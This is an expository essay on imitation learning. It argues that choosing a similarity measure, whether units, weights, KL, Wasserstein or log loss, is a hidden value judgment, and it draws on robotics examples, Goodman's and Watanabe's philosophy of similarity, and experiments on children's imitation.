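# How the choice of similarity measure decides what an imitating AI system learns to value

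## What an agent is rewarded for when it imitates

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recorded examples of the behaviour its designers want, rather than from hand-written rules or a numerical score for success. Engineers have used it to teach model helicopters to fly aerobatics and robots to play table tennis, and the usual way of training a language model on text is a special case of it. It is useful because people can often show how to do something without being able to write down what makes the result good. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, gives driving and knot-tying as examples.

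Each recorded example is a demonstration. The person or system that gives it is the demonstrator, and the system that learns from it is the imitator. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation, usually with probabilities, so that running one policy many times produces a spread, or distribution, of trajectories. In these terms Osa and colleagues write imitation as an optimisation problem:

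π* = arg min D(q, p)

Here q is the distribution of behaviour that the demonstrator's policy produces, p is the distribution that the imitator's policy produces, and D is a similarity measure, a function that scores how alike the two are (a low score means a close match). π* is the policy with the lowest D. Some methods minimise D directly, and others turn it into a reward. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) compares each step the agent takes with the nearest part of the demonstrations that earlier steps have not used up, and gives a reward that shrinks exponentially as the distance grows. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as it can. The agent is rewarded for doing the task well only to the extent that doing so lowers D.

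### Carrying a full cup

Suppose a robot has to copy a person carrying a full cup of coffee across a room. A recorder measures how far each attempt strays from the demonstrated path, how far the cup tilts and how long the walk takes.

| | Path deviation | Tilt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0 m | 0° | 10 s |
| Attempt A | 0.1 m | 40° | 10 s |
| Attempt B | 1.5 m | 0° | 12 s |

Attempt A keeps almost exactly to the route but pours coffee on the floor. Attempt B takes a longer route and arrives two seconds late with the cup still full. The obvious measure is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each column. With tilt in radians, 40 degrees is about 0.7, so attempt A lies √(0.1² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.7 from the demonstration and attempt B lies √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 away, which makes the spilling attempt nearer. With tilt in degrees, attempt A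 lies about 40 away and attempt B still lies 2.5 away, so attempt B is nearer. The demonstration, the attempts and the formula are the same in both cases, so the choice of units alone decides whether spilling matters.

The choice of units sets how much tilt counts the same as a metre of detour. The first calculation treats one radian of tilt as equal to one metre of detour, and the second treats one degree as equal to one metre. The ranking reverses when one radian counts as about 3.6 metres, and the designer can't tell from the demonstration which side of that figure to choose. Roboticists know this problem well. *Important Metric Spaces for Motion Planning* (LaValle, 2020) points out that switching an angle from radians to degrees produces "two very different metrics" for a robot that moves and turns in a plane. *Metrics proposed for measuring the distance between two rigid-body poses*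 (Di Gregorio, 2023) reviews decades of attempts to combine rotation with translation and finds that a formula that adds the two always needs weights, which make it "intrinsically arbitrary".

One way to avoid choosing a unit is to use a measure LaValle describes, the greatest distance any point of the moving body travels, which puts turning and shifting on one scale of length. But this measure works badly for the cup. Tilting a cup by 40 degrees moves a point ten centimetres above its base by only seven centimetres or so, whereas attempt B moves the whole cup by a metre and a half, so the spill counts for very little. Di Gregorio reports a benchmark with the same bias, in which a sensible measure for robot arms must assign a far larger distance to a shift of about six side-lengths than to a turn of five degrees, the reverse of what one would want for a brimful cup.

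Another option is to derive the weights from the data. Dadashi and colleagues divide each dimension by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, which cancels the units. If the tilt in a set of recorded carries typically varied by 2 degrees, the path by half a metre and the time by one second, attempt A would be at a distance of about 20 and attempt B about 3.6. Most coffee drinkers would also prefer B. But the method assumes that demonstrators keep whatever matters steady and let the rest vary, so it would also penalize the robot heavily for departing from a steady but pointless habit, such as holding an elbow at a particular height.

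### The measures

Two measures are common for comparing single actions. Squared error suits actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle. It averages (a − â)² over the recorded situations, where a is the demonstrator's action and â the imitator's. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of ten degrees adds as much to the total as a hundred errors of one degree. Log loss suits an imitator that assigns probabilities to actions. It averages −log p(a|s), where p(a|s) is the probability the imitator gives to the demonstrator's action a in situation s. The loss for a single action is 0.69 if that probability is one half, 4.6 if it is one in a hundred, and infinite if it is zero. Behavioural cloning, which trains the imitator to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation, commonly uses one of these two measures.

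The remaining measures compare whole distributions. Suppose the demonstrator takes the direct route nine times in ten, takes the long way once (as in attempt B), and never spills. One imitator (the direct imitator) always takes the direct route. Another (the spilling imitator) takes the direct route eight times in ten, takes the long way once, and spills once (as in attempt A).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in its forward direction is

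KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. The weights q(x) come from the demonstrator, so the measure punishes an imitator for leaving out anything the demonstrator does, without limit if the imitator never does it. Log loss amounts to the same thing: as *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) notes, the two differ only by a constant that depends on the demonstrator. The reverse direction exchanges the roles:

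KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Reverse KL takes its weights from the imitator, and its penalty is unlimited if the imitator does anything the demonstrator never does. It is called mode-seeking because it lets the imitator concentrate on a part of the demonstrator's behavior that it can match. Forward KL is called mode-covering because it pushes the imitator to spread probability over everything the demonstrator does.

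The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of p and q from their even mixture m = (p + q)/2, giving ½KL(q‖m) + ½KL(p‖m). Swapping p and q does not change its value, which never exceeds log 2. Total variation, ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event.

The Wasserstein distance works differently. It treats one distribution as piles of earth and the other as holes, and finds the cheapest way to fill the holes:

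W(q, p) = min Σ γ(x, y) d(x, y)

where γ(x, y) is the amount of probability carried from x to y, the minimum runs over all plans that turn one distribution into the other, and d(x, y) is the ground cost, the distance between two single outcomes. Somebody has to supply d. The table takes it from the cup calculation, once with radians and once with degrees.

| Measure | Direct imitator | Spilling imitator | Nearer to the demonstrator |
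|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.11 | spilling |
| Reverse KL | 0.11 | infinite | direct |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.036 | 0.036 | almost a tie |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 | tie |
| Wasserstein, radians | 0.25 | 0.07 | spilling |
| Wasserstein, degrees | 0.25 | 4.0 | direct |

Forward KL ranks the imitator that spills as the better match, because the other one never takes the harmless detour. Total variation ranks the two equally. This is because both measures, along with reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, are f-divergences, a family that *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses to unify several imitation methods. Every f-divergence depends only on the probabilities that the demonstrator and the imitator give to each outcome, and does not account for what the outcomes are or how much they differ from one another.

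In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) compare two identical distributions on parallel lines a distance θ apart. For any θ other than zero, total variation is 1, Jensen-Shannon is log 2 and KL is infinite in both directions, so none of these measures distinguishes a near miss from a wide one. The Wasserstein distance does, because it equals θ. Total variation also has an implicit ground cost. *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (2022) observes that it is the Wasserstein distance with a ground cost that puts every pair of different outcomes equally far apart, which makes a detour and a scalded foot equally large mistakes.

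Some later methods estimate some of these quantities with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from the imitator's behaviour. Others measure distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network produces to represent images, videos or text.

### When the choice matters

If the imitator can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, most of these differences between measures are harmless. A perfect match minimises any divergence (Arenz and Neumann, 2020, *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*), and every distribution measure above reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals q (for Wasserstein, provided the ground cost separates every two outcomes). The choice of measure then doesn't change where training ends, though it may affect how fast or how stably training gets there.

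*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger version of this reassurance for log loss. If the demonstrator's policy is among those the imitator can learn, training on log loss brings the two policies close in Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between distributions. The bound on the squared distance is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. For any quality score r between 0 and 1, such as whether a piece of code is correct, the imitator's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than the Hellinger distance. This guarantee covers all such scores at once and doesn't require anyone to know r.

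The guarantee fails when the demonstrator's policy lies outside the set. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best available policy has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε², but minimizing log loss selects another whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the number of steps, up to a ceiling. Similarly, the two directions of KL share a minimum over all distributions, but *Distilling Policy Distillation* points out that their minima differ once the designer restricts the search to some of those distributions.

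Exact copying is harmless except when the measure compares only some features of behaviour, because such a measure can reach zero without an exact copy. If the recorder had left tilt out of the cup table, attempt A would have scored as a near-perfect match, and a robot that walked the demonstrated path in exactly ten seconds with the cup upside down would have scored as a perfect one.

Inexact imitation, in which the imitator cannot reproduce what the demonstrator did, is the normal condition, and it has three sources.

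The first is ability. A network may be too small to represent the behaviour, as when a weaker language model learns from a stronger one, or training may fail to find the best policy the network can represent. The imitator may also perceive less than the demonstrator. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars that cannot read the hand gestures a human driver responds to at a junction.

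The data are the second source. It is usually impractical to demonstrate every situation, so the imitator ends up in some where no one has shown it what to do. It must then generalize from the examples, using some measure of which recorded situation is most like the present one.

The third obstacle to exact imitation is the robot's body. A motion that is easy for a person may be impossible for a humanoid robot with different joints and proportions. Even a robot of the same make and model as the demonstrator's differs from it because of wear and small manufacturing defects, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note. More data can fix a shortage of data, and a better algorithm can fix a poor search, but neither changes the robot's body. A robot with a shorter arm than the demonstrator's has to give up the path of the hand, the angle of the elbow or the timing, and the similarity measure determines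 which.

### The claim

In the cup example, the similarity measure ranks spilling against lateness, which the demonstration does not do. A value judgment, in the sense used here, is a ranking of which differences matter that the data do not determine. It can be a moral judgment but need not be. Research on fair algorithms offers a close parallel. One school in that field requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so it has to measure how similar two people are. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) imagines two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, one of them from a poorer family. A measure that ignores wealth rates them as nearly identical. Fleisher argues that whether it should ignore wealth is a moral question, which someone must answer before measuring anything.

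The judgment is hidden when someone makes it by choosing a technical setting, such as a unit, a weight or a loss function. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) finds this in the fairness literature, where the similarity of two people is an "essentially contested construct" and papers often play down the disagreement. In imitation learning, the reasons for a setting may have little to do with how it ranks mistakes. Forward KL is relatively easy to minimise, and reverse KL often is not, according to Osa and colleagues. Arjovsky and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance largely because it gives the training algorithm a usable gradient. These reasons also reflect values of a kind. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that technical choices are value-laden because they promote traits the builders think desirable, and it includes cognitive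 values such as using resources sparingly. A team that picks log loss to save compute has made a value judgment about computing resources, and has also adopted a ranking of mistakes.

The claim to be tested is that choosing a similarity measure for inexact imitation is a value judgment hidden in a technical setting. An engineer could fairly reply that nobody deploys a robot just because its Wasserstein distance is low. People watch it walk, see the coffee on the floor and change the weights, so they make the judgment openly when they evaluate the robot. That reply is good where failures are easy to see. The claim would also be weaker if agents trained on different measures behaved alike in practice, or if enough demonstrations could determine the weights without a further assumption like the one about steady habits. Some designers also make the choice explicit. Ke and colleagues ask how an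 imitator that cannot match its demonstrator should "fail elegantly and safely", and pick their divergence to suit the answer.

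## 1969 to 2007: philosophers, psychologists and roboticists on what counts as similar

In the cup example, someone had to decide how much a spill counts against a delay. Philosophers had already noticed the more general problem that calling two things alike means very little until one adds in what respect. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued this in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay from the early 1970s that later appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020).

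One of the strictures concerns repeated behaviour. A person may throw a tennis ball at a barn door twice with quite different movements, and we still say that they did the same thing again. But if we ask someone who has just swatted a fly to do the same thing again, they may reasonably ask whether we mean swatting another fly or repeating the same motions. Goodman concludes that two events count as the same act because they share certain features, and that overall resemblance has little to do with it. The score determines which features matter for two performances of a symphony, while for everyday actions they depend on our aims and interests.

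The importance of each feature changes as easily as the choice of features. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about their destination. Goodman also imagines three glasses, two with colourless liquid and one with bright red liquid. The colourless two look most alike, but one contains water and the other hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person should group it with the plain water.

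Goodman extends the argument to prediction. Suppose a few measurements on a graph lie along a straight line. Wherever the next point falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones, so the future is certain to resemble the past in some way. An imitator has the same problem in a situation that nobody demonstrated, because infinitely many rules fit the recorded actions but lead to different actions next.

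Specifying how two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" redundant. To say that two suitcases are similar in being heavy is just to say that both are heavy. On this view, a similarity measure is shorthand for a list of features and weights that someone has to choose.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if all properties are counted, every pair of different things shares the same number of them. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this measure an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Counting every property therefore doesn't avoid the need to choose features when measuring similarity. Blumson sets out the general proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

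Suppose someone demonstrates a task by putting a block in a box with the right hand. An observer records two features of each attempt: whether it uses the right hand, and whether the block ends up in the box. That gives four kinds of attempt. The demonstration, D, uses the right hand and gets the block in. Attempt A uses the right hand but misses the box. Attempt B uses the left hand and gets the block in. Attempt C uses the left hand and misses.

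A predicate is a description that an attempt either fits or doesn't. Two predicates that fit the same kinds of attempt count as one, so a predicate can be treated as a set of kinds. "In the box" is the set {D, B}, and "right hand or in the box" is {D, A, B}. Each of the four kinds is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one that fits every attempt and one that fits none.

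A predicate fits two different kinds only if both are in its set. Each of the other two kinds can be in or out, so any two kinds share 2 × 2 = 4 predicates.

| Attempt | Difference from the demonstration | Predicates it shares with the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| A | misses the box | right hand; right hand or in the box; right hand or missed; any attempt |
| B | uses the left hand | in the box; right hand or in the box; left hand or in the box; any attempt |
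| C | both | right hand exactly when in the box; right hand or missed; left hand or in the box; any attempt |

Attempt C gets both things wrong and still has as much in common with the demonstration as A or B. The same reasoning applies to any number of kinds. With n kinds, there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Using proportions instead of counts doesn't help because, as Blumson shows, equal numbers of predicates fit both kinds, only the first, and only the second. The two kinds therefore always share one third of the predicates that fit at least one of them.

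Some pairs are more alike than others only if some predicates count more than others. If "in the box" has a weight of 1 and every other predicate has a weight of 0, attempt B matches the demonstration perfectly and attempt A doesn't match at all. If "right hand" has the weight instead, the results are reversed.

There is no logical reason to treat "right hand" and "in the box" as the real features and the other fourteen predicates as artificial. Counting only those two gives A and B one match each and puts C last, which seems sensible, but this is also a weighting, with two ones and fourteen zeros. Another observer could record "in the box" and "right hand exactly when in the box", which tell the four kinds apart just as well. Attempt C, which used the wrong hand and missed the box, now shares one feature with the demonstration, while attempt A, which only missed the box, shares none, so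 C counts as more similar. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) puts the theorem in the same class as Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, in which a contrived colour word fits all the emeralds seen so far as well as "green" does.

Some philosophers hold that certain properties are objectively privileged. David Armstrong, for example, denied that there are negative or either-or properties. Blumson argues that Armstrong's rules are so strict that each thing ends up with a single property. Any two different things would then have nothing in common, and the degree of resemblance would be constant again, this time at zero. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them, provided that a predicate never weighs less than a vaguer one that follows from it, so "right hand or missed" can't outweigh "right hand". But this condition does not rank "right hand", "in the box" and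 "right hand exactly when in the box" against each other, because none of them follows from another.

Philosophers also disagree about what the weights are. Goodman took them to be degrees of importance, which depend on who is comparing and why. David Lewis took them to be degrees of naturalness, which don't depend on anybody. If Lewis is right, a weighting can be factually mistaken, and choosing one need not be a value judgment. However, Lewis's best examples of natural properties come from fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and Blumson points out that ordinary objects don't typically resemble each other in those respects. It is hard to see how physics could be used to decide whether the hand or the box matters more.

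### The reply from psychology

Anyone watching the block task would judge attempt C a worse copy than the others. People and other animals give some predicates more weight than others, and an animal that saw no special likeness between one tiger and the next would be unlikely to survive for long. Psychologists have therefore looked to the mind for the respects in which things count as similar. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) find it too narrow to say that hard-wired perception supplies these respects. They argue that the process of comparison itself provides an important part of the constraint, so the features people attend to in one thing depend partly on what they are comparing it with.

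This is a good reply to anyone who thinks similarity is meaningless, but Goodman did not think so. He accepted that judgments of likeness are quite definite and useful in an ordinary context. Even if the reply is right, the ranking comes partly from whoever makes the comparison. People get their weights from evolution, upbringing and the task in front of them. A robot has no such history, so it gets its weights from its designers or from data they select.

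Designers could make a similarity measure weigh features as people do by training it on people's similarity judgments. They would still have to decide whose judgments to collect and for what purpose, since the pilot and the suitcase owner would give different answers. Goodman doubted that even careful laboratory comparisons of colours or musical tones reveal a likeness that already existed. He thought the comparisons create a standard, which everyday judgment then tends to follow.

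### Robots with different bodies

Roboticists took up the question because their machines could not move like people. A group at the University of Hertfordshire named this difficulty the correspondence problem. The imitator watches a demonstrator reach a series of subgoals and has to find actions that let its own body reach corresponding subgoals. Animals have to solve this problem too. Dolphins imitating people have used the mouth in place of a hand, and have tossed back a ball with the tail in place of both arms.

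Deciding what counts as corresponding is the hard part. In *Like Me?*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2001) argue that the success of an attempt to imitate depends on criteria set by someone outside or by the agent itself. They express those criteria as measures of difference, which can guide the robot's learning.

The group sorts its measures into three families. An action measure compares movements, a state measure compares postures, and an effect measure compares what happens to objects or to the body's place among them. For two bodies with the same joints, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation*, give these basic versions of the first two:

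state difference = Σ |sⱼ − ŝⱼ|

action difference = Σ |aⱼ − âⱼ|

Here sⱼ is the demonstrator's angle at joint j, aⱼ is the change in that angle during the movement, and the hats mark the same quantities for the imitator. Suppose the demonstrator's elbow turns from 20 to 50 degrees and the imitator's elbow starts at 0. The action difference is zero if the imitator stops at 30 degrees, and the state difference is zero if it stops at 50.

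If the bodies differ, the designer must also use a table of weights to specify which joints correspond. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2007), in *Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation*, tried several such tables in simulation. One mapped a person's arms and legs to the four legs of a dog-like robot. Another mapped the right arm to the robot's head and the left arm to its tail. For a robot with no legs, they set the weights for the demonstrator's legs to zero, which removed kicking from the comparison.

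Even when only effects are copied, so that it doesn't matter whose arm moved the block, a single push can have several correct copies. Suppose a person slides a block 10 cm to the right, from (10, 10) to (20, 10) on a table marked in centimetres, with two other objects at (10, 30) and (30, 30). On the robot's table, the block starts at (30, 25) and the other two objects are at (10, 40) and (20, 40). *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, defines three measures that apply here.

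| Effect measure | What the robot has to match | Where its block ends up | How the block moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | the shift | (40, 25) | 10 cm right |
| Absolute position | the final spot on the table | (20, 10) | 10 cm left, 15 cm down |
| Relative position | the angles of the triangle the three objects form | (15, 30) | 15 cm left, 5 cm up |

Each robot gets a perfect score on its own measure. But the robot that copied the 10 cm shift has left the block 25 cm from the correct absolute position.

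Alissandrakis and colleagues illustrate everyday uses of all three measures with a dinner table. A salad bowl goes in the middle of the table (absolute position), forks go beside plates (relative position), and a host repeats the whole arrangement for each guest (relative displacement). They also observe that the measures agree whenever the robot's objects start exactly where the demonstrator's did. More generally, the choice of measure is harmless as long as an exact copy is possible.

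The Hertfordshire group ran a similar test with a human demonstrator who rearranged red, green and blue blocks on a 50 cm square. In simulation, the imitator started from a different layout and successfully copied the red block by absolute position, the green one by relative displacement and the blue one by relative position. Alissandrakis and colleagues had picked these measures in advance, and say there may be no single correct choice.

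A designer also has to choose the granularity, or how finely the imitator must follow the demonstration. In *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn explore this choice with simulated chess pieces that imitate one another's walks across a board. At the coarsest setting, only the total displacement counts. A middle setting compares the displacement of each move, and the finest also includes every square the demonstrator slides across. If a queen moves three squares east, a knight can reach the same square in three hops, but it needs nine to land on each of the squares in turn. A bishop can't copy a single step east at any setting, because it can't leave squares of its own colour, so it ends on a nearby square instead.

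In another of the group's simulations, a robot arm draws a looping pattern with its tip while an imitating arm copies it. Both arms start with three segments of length 20. The experimenters shorten the imitator's middle segment by one unit after each attempt, until it is half its original length. An imitator trained on the action measure draws a smaller version of the pattern, while one trained on the state measure, which here compares joint positions, changes its movements to preserve the pattern's shape.

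Alissandrakis and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric "determines, in part, what will be imitated", and elsewhere they write that it can have "extreme qualitative effects" on the imitator's behaviour. Their evidence comes from small simulations with hand-picked measures. These simulations show that reasonable measures can lead to opposite movements, but not how often this happens in a system that learns from a large body of data. The group hoped that robots would eventually work out the right measure themselves, from repeated demonstrations or signals such as pointing. Pointing would help because it adds information that the movement itself does not contain.

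### What children copy

Children have bodies similar to those of the adults they imitate, and they can often copy either the form of an action or its purpose. Two experiments have shaped the discussion of which one children copy.

In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 27 infants aged 14 months an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with the forehead. Some infants saw the adult do this with both hands free on the table, while others saw the adult pretend to be cold and use both hands to hold a blanket around the shoulders. When the infants had their turn with the lamp a week later, 69% of those who had seen free hands used their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands.

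Both groups saw the same head movement and the same lit lamp, so an infant with fixed weights on action and effect should have copied the movement equally often in either group. Gergely and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because infants expect adults to act efficiently. If an adult's hands are free and she still uses her forehead, she must have a reason, so the movement is worth copying. If her hands are full, she has no better option, but the infant does and can ignore the movement.

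Others doubt that the infants reasoned this way. Paulus and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation in Infancy*, point out that infants of this age have to brace their hands on the table to lean that far forward. The free-handed adult sat the same way, so the infants may have copied that movement because it matched one they could make. Beisert and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking "Rational Imitation" in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket distracted the infants. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were in each condition, they got the opposite pattern. If either explanation is right, the infants' selective copying doesn't show that they understood the adult's purpose.

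Older children can copy the form of an action even when they can see that it has no useful effect. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, gave three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees a puzzle box with a reward inside. A human demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then used the stick through an opening in the front to get the reward. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was transparent, which made it visible that the first step was useless. The children copied the useless step on both boxes, while the chimpanzees copied it on the opaque box and tended to skip it on the transparent one, as an imitator with an effect measure would once it could see what caused what.

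Psychologists call this over-imitation, and they disagree about what the children are trying to match. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*, found that children kept copying unnecessary steps even after being trained to spot them and told to leave them out. They propose that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how an object works. On that account, the child wants the reward and is mistaken about how the box works. On a rival account, children see the extra step as part of doing the task properly, so they care about the form itself. Either account could explain why a child pokes the stick into the top of the box, so Kenward (2012) looked at how preschoolers react to someone else's attempt. The children often protested when a puppet left out an unnecessary step, as if it had broken a rule.

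## From 1989: copying actions one step at a time

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to train an imitator. It treats each recorded situation separately and takes the demonstrator's action as the correct one. The method dates back to 1964, according to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), and is still the most widely used way to learn from a fixed set of recordings.

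*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes an influential early example, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a laser range reading, and chose among 45 steering directions. It learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct direction, without any human demonstrations. It then drove the van along 400 metres of woodland path at half a metre per second. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991), the network learned from a person driving the van. After about five minutes of training, it could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

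### What the score counts

Behavioural cloning looks for the policy π with the lowest average penalty over the recorded steps:

(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is what the demonstrator did in it, N is the number of recorded steps, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch, such as squared error or log loss (with log loss, the method minimises forward KL). Every step has the same weight, 1/N, so a wrong action on an empty road counts as much as the same wrong action beside a pedestrian. The penalty compares only the system's action with the demonstrator's and ignores what happens next.

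Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 steps and the driver brakes in only one, for a child. An imitator that never brakes gets 99.9% of the actions right. Log loss has nearly the same problem. An imitator that gives braking a probability of one in a thousand at every step, whatever the camera shows, has an average loss of 0.008, while a perfect imitator has a loss of 0. Learning to notice the child therefore lowers the average loss by only 0.008.

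The van learned to return to the middle of the road and to take bends because Pomerleau made both count for more in training than they did in the driver's own record. The human driver kept to the middle, so the recordings contained no examples of getting back to it. To supply some, Pomerleau's software shifted each camera image sideways by up to 1.75 metres, in seven steps to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering direction to match. The program also kept a store of 200 road scenes. Whenever 15 new scenes arrived, they replaced the ten that the network already predicted best and five others chosen at random, which stopped long straight stretches from crowding out the bends.

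Pomerleau also had to decide how to measure the error when the network chose a wrong direction. In the 1989 version, the target was a "hill" of activation, highest at the correct direction and falling to zero five units away on either side. If we compare two such hills by squared error, a direction one unit off gives an error of 0.47 and a direction nine units off gives 7.1. The error stays at 7.1 for anything further off, because the hills no longer overlap, so this measure can't distinguish a bad swerve from a worse one beyond that point.

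### An obstacle in the road

Now suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of the demonstrators steer left, which we can record as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. If the imitator has to output a single number a, its expected squared error is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

This is lowest at a = 0, so the best imitator by this measure drives straight into the obstacle, which none of the demonstrators did.

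The expected absolute error is ½|a + 1| + ½|a − 1|, which equals 1 for every a between −1 and +1, so the error is the same for going left, going right and hitting the obstacle. Any majority for one side breaks the tie. If 60% of the demonstrators go left, absolute error is lowest at −1, which avoids the obstacle, while squared error is lowest at −0.2, which probably still ends in a crash.

Log loss can do better, because it applies to an imitator that gives a probability to each option.

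| Imitator | Left | Straight | Right | Log loss | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both options | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | none |
| Sometimes goes straight | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1 in 10 |
| Nearly always goes left | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 2.31 | none |

The best policy by this measure has two peaks and never hits anything. But, as in the cup example, log loss can give a better score to an imitator that sometimes fails than to a safe one that neglects an option. Here, the imitator that crashes one time in ten scores much better than the one that nearly always goes left.

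The benefit of log loss also depends on which distributions the policy can represent. If the network can only produce a bell curve over steering angles, log loss is lowest for a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If an obstacle blocks every angle from −0.5 to 0.5, this imitator crashes 38% of the time. Roboticists now often use diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) notes that the usual argument for these policies is that they can represent several strategies at once.

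An imitator that keeps both options can still go wrong if it chooses between them again at every moment. ALVINN had this problem at forks in the road. The network could output two very different directions, one for each branch, and the van followed whichever was stronger at the time. Pomerleau reports that the steering often oscillated between them.

### How small errors compound

A wrong action changes what the imitator sees next. If a car drifts towards the verge, its camera shows a view that the demonstrator never had, so the next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

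Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard analysis. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate in the situations the demonstrator met, and let T be the number of steps in a run. The expected number of mistakes in a run can then be as high as T²ε. To see why, take a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand. There are three possibilities:

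- If the imitator recovers from each mistake at once, it makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average.
- If it never recovers and is equally likely to slip at any step, a slip ruins about half the run, and the average is about 5.
- If it never recovers and all its errors come at the first step, it has a 10% chance of ruining all 100 steps, so the average is 10.

The training score is the same in all three cases.

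Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The imitator drives, the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and these examples join the training data before the next round. The bound then falls to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately after. On a wide, empty road u is small, but at the edge of a cliff it can be as large as T, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain cloning. DAgger changes the situations in which actions are compared, but how much a mismatch matters still depends on u, which is not part of the comparison. DAgger also needs a demonstrator available during training, and de Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained imitator gets into.

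Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth can be avoided. The guarantee for log loss described earlier need not weaken as runs get longer, provided that the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range and the network uses the same parameters at every step. This is because the log losses at each step add up to the log loss of the whole sequence of actions. In tests with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between imitator and demonstrator did not widen as runs got longer.

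This reassurance doesn't fully extend to continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel or moving a robot joint. It depends on matching the demonstrator in a distance such as total variation, which treats any two different actions as completely different. If the demonstrator always steers at exactly 10 degrees, an imitator that always steers at 10.001 degrees is completely wrong under this measure, and no finite amount of data guarantees an exact match. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for smooth, deterministic imitators, the error when the imitator acts can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself, and no algorithm that learns only from the recordings can prevent it.

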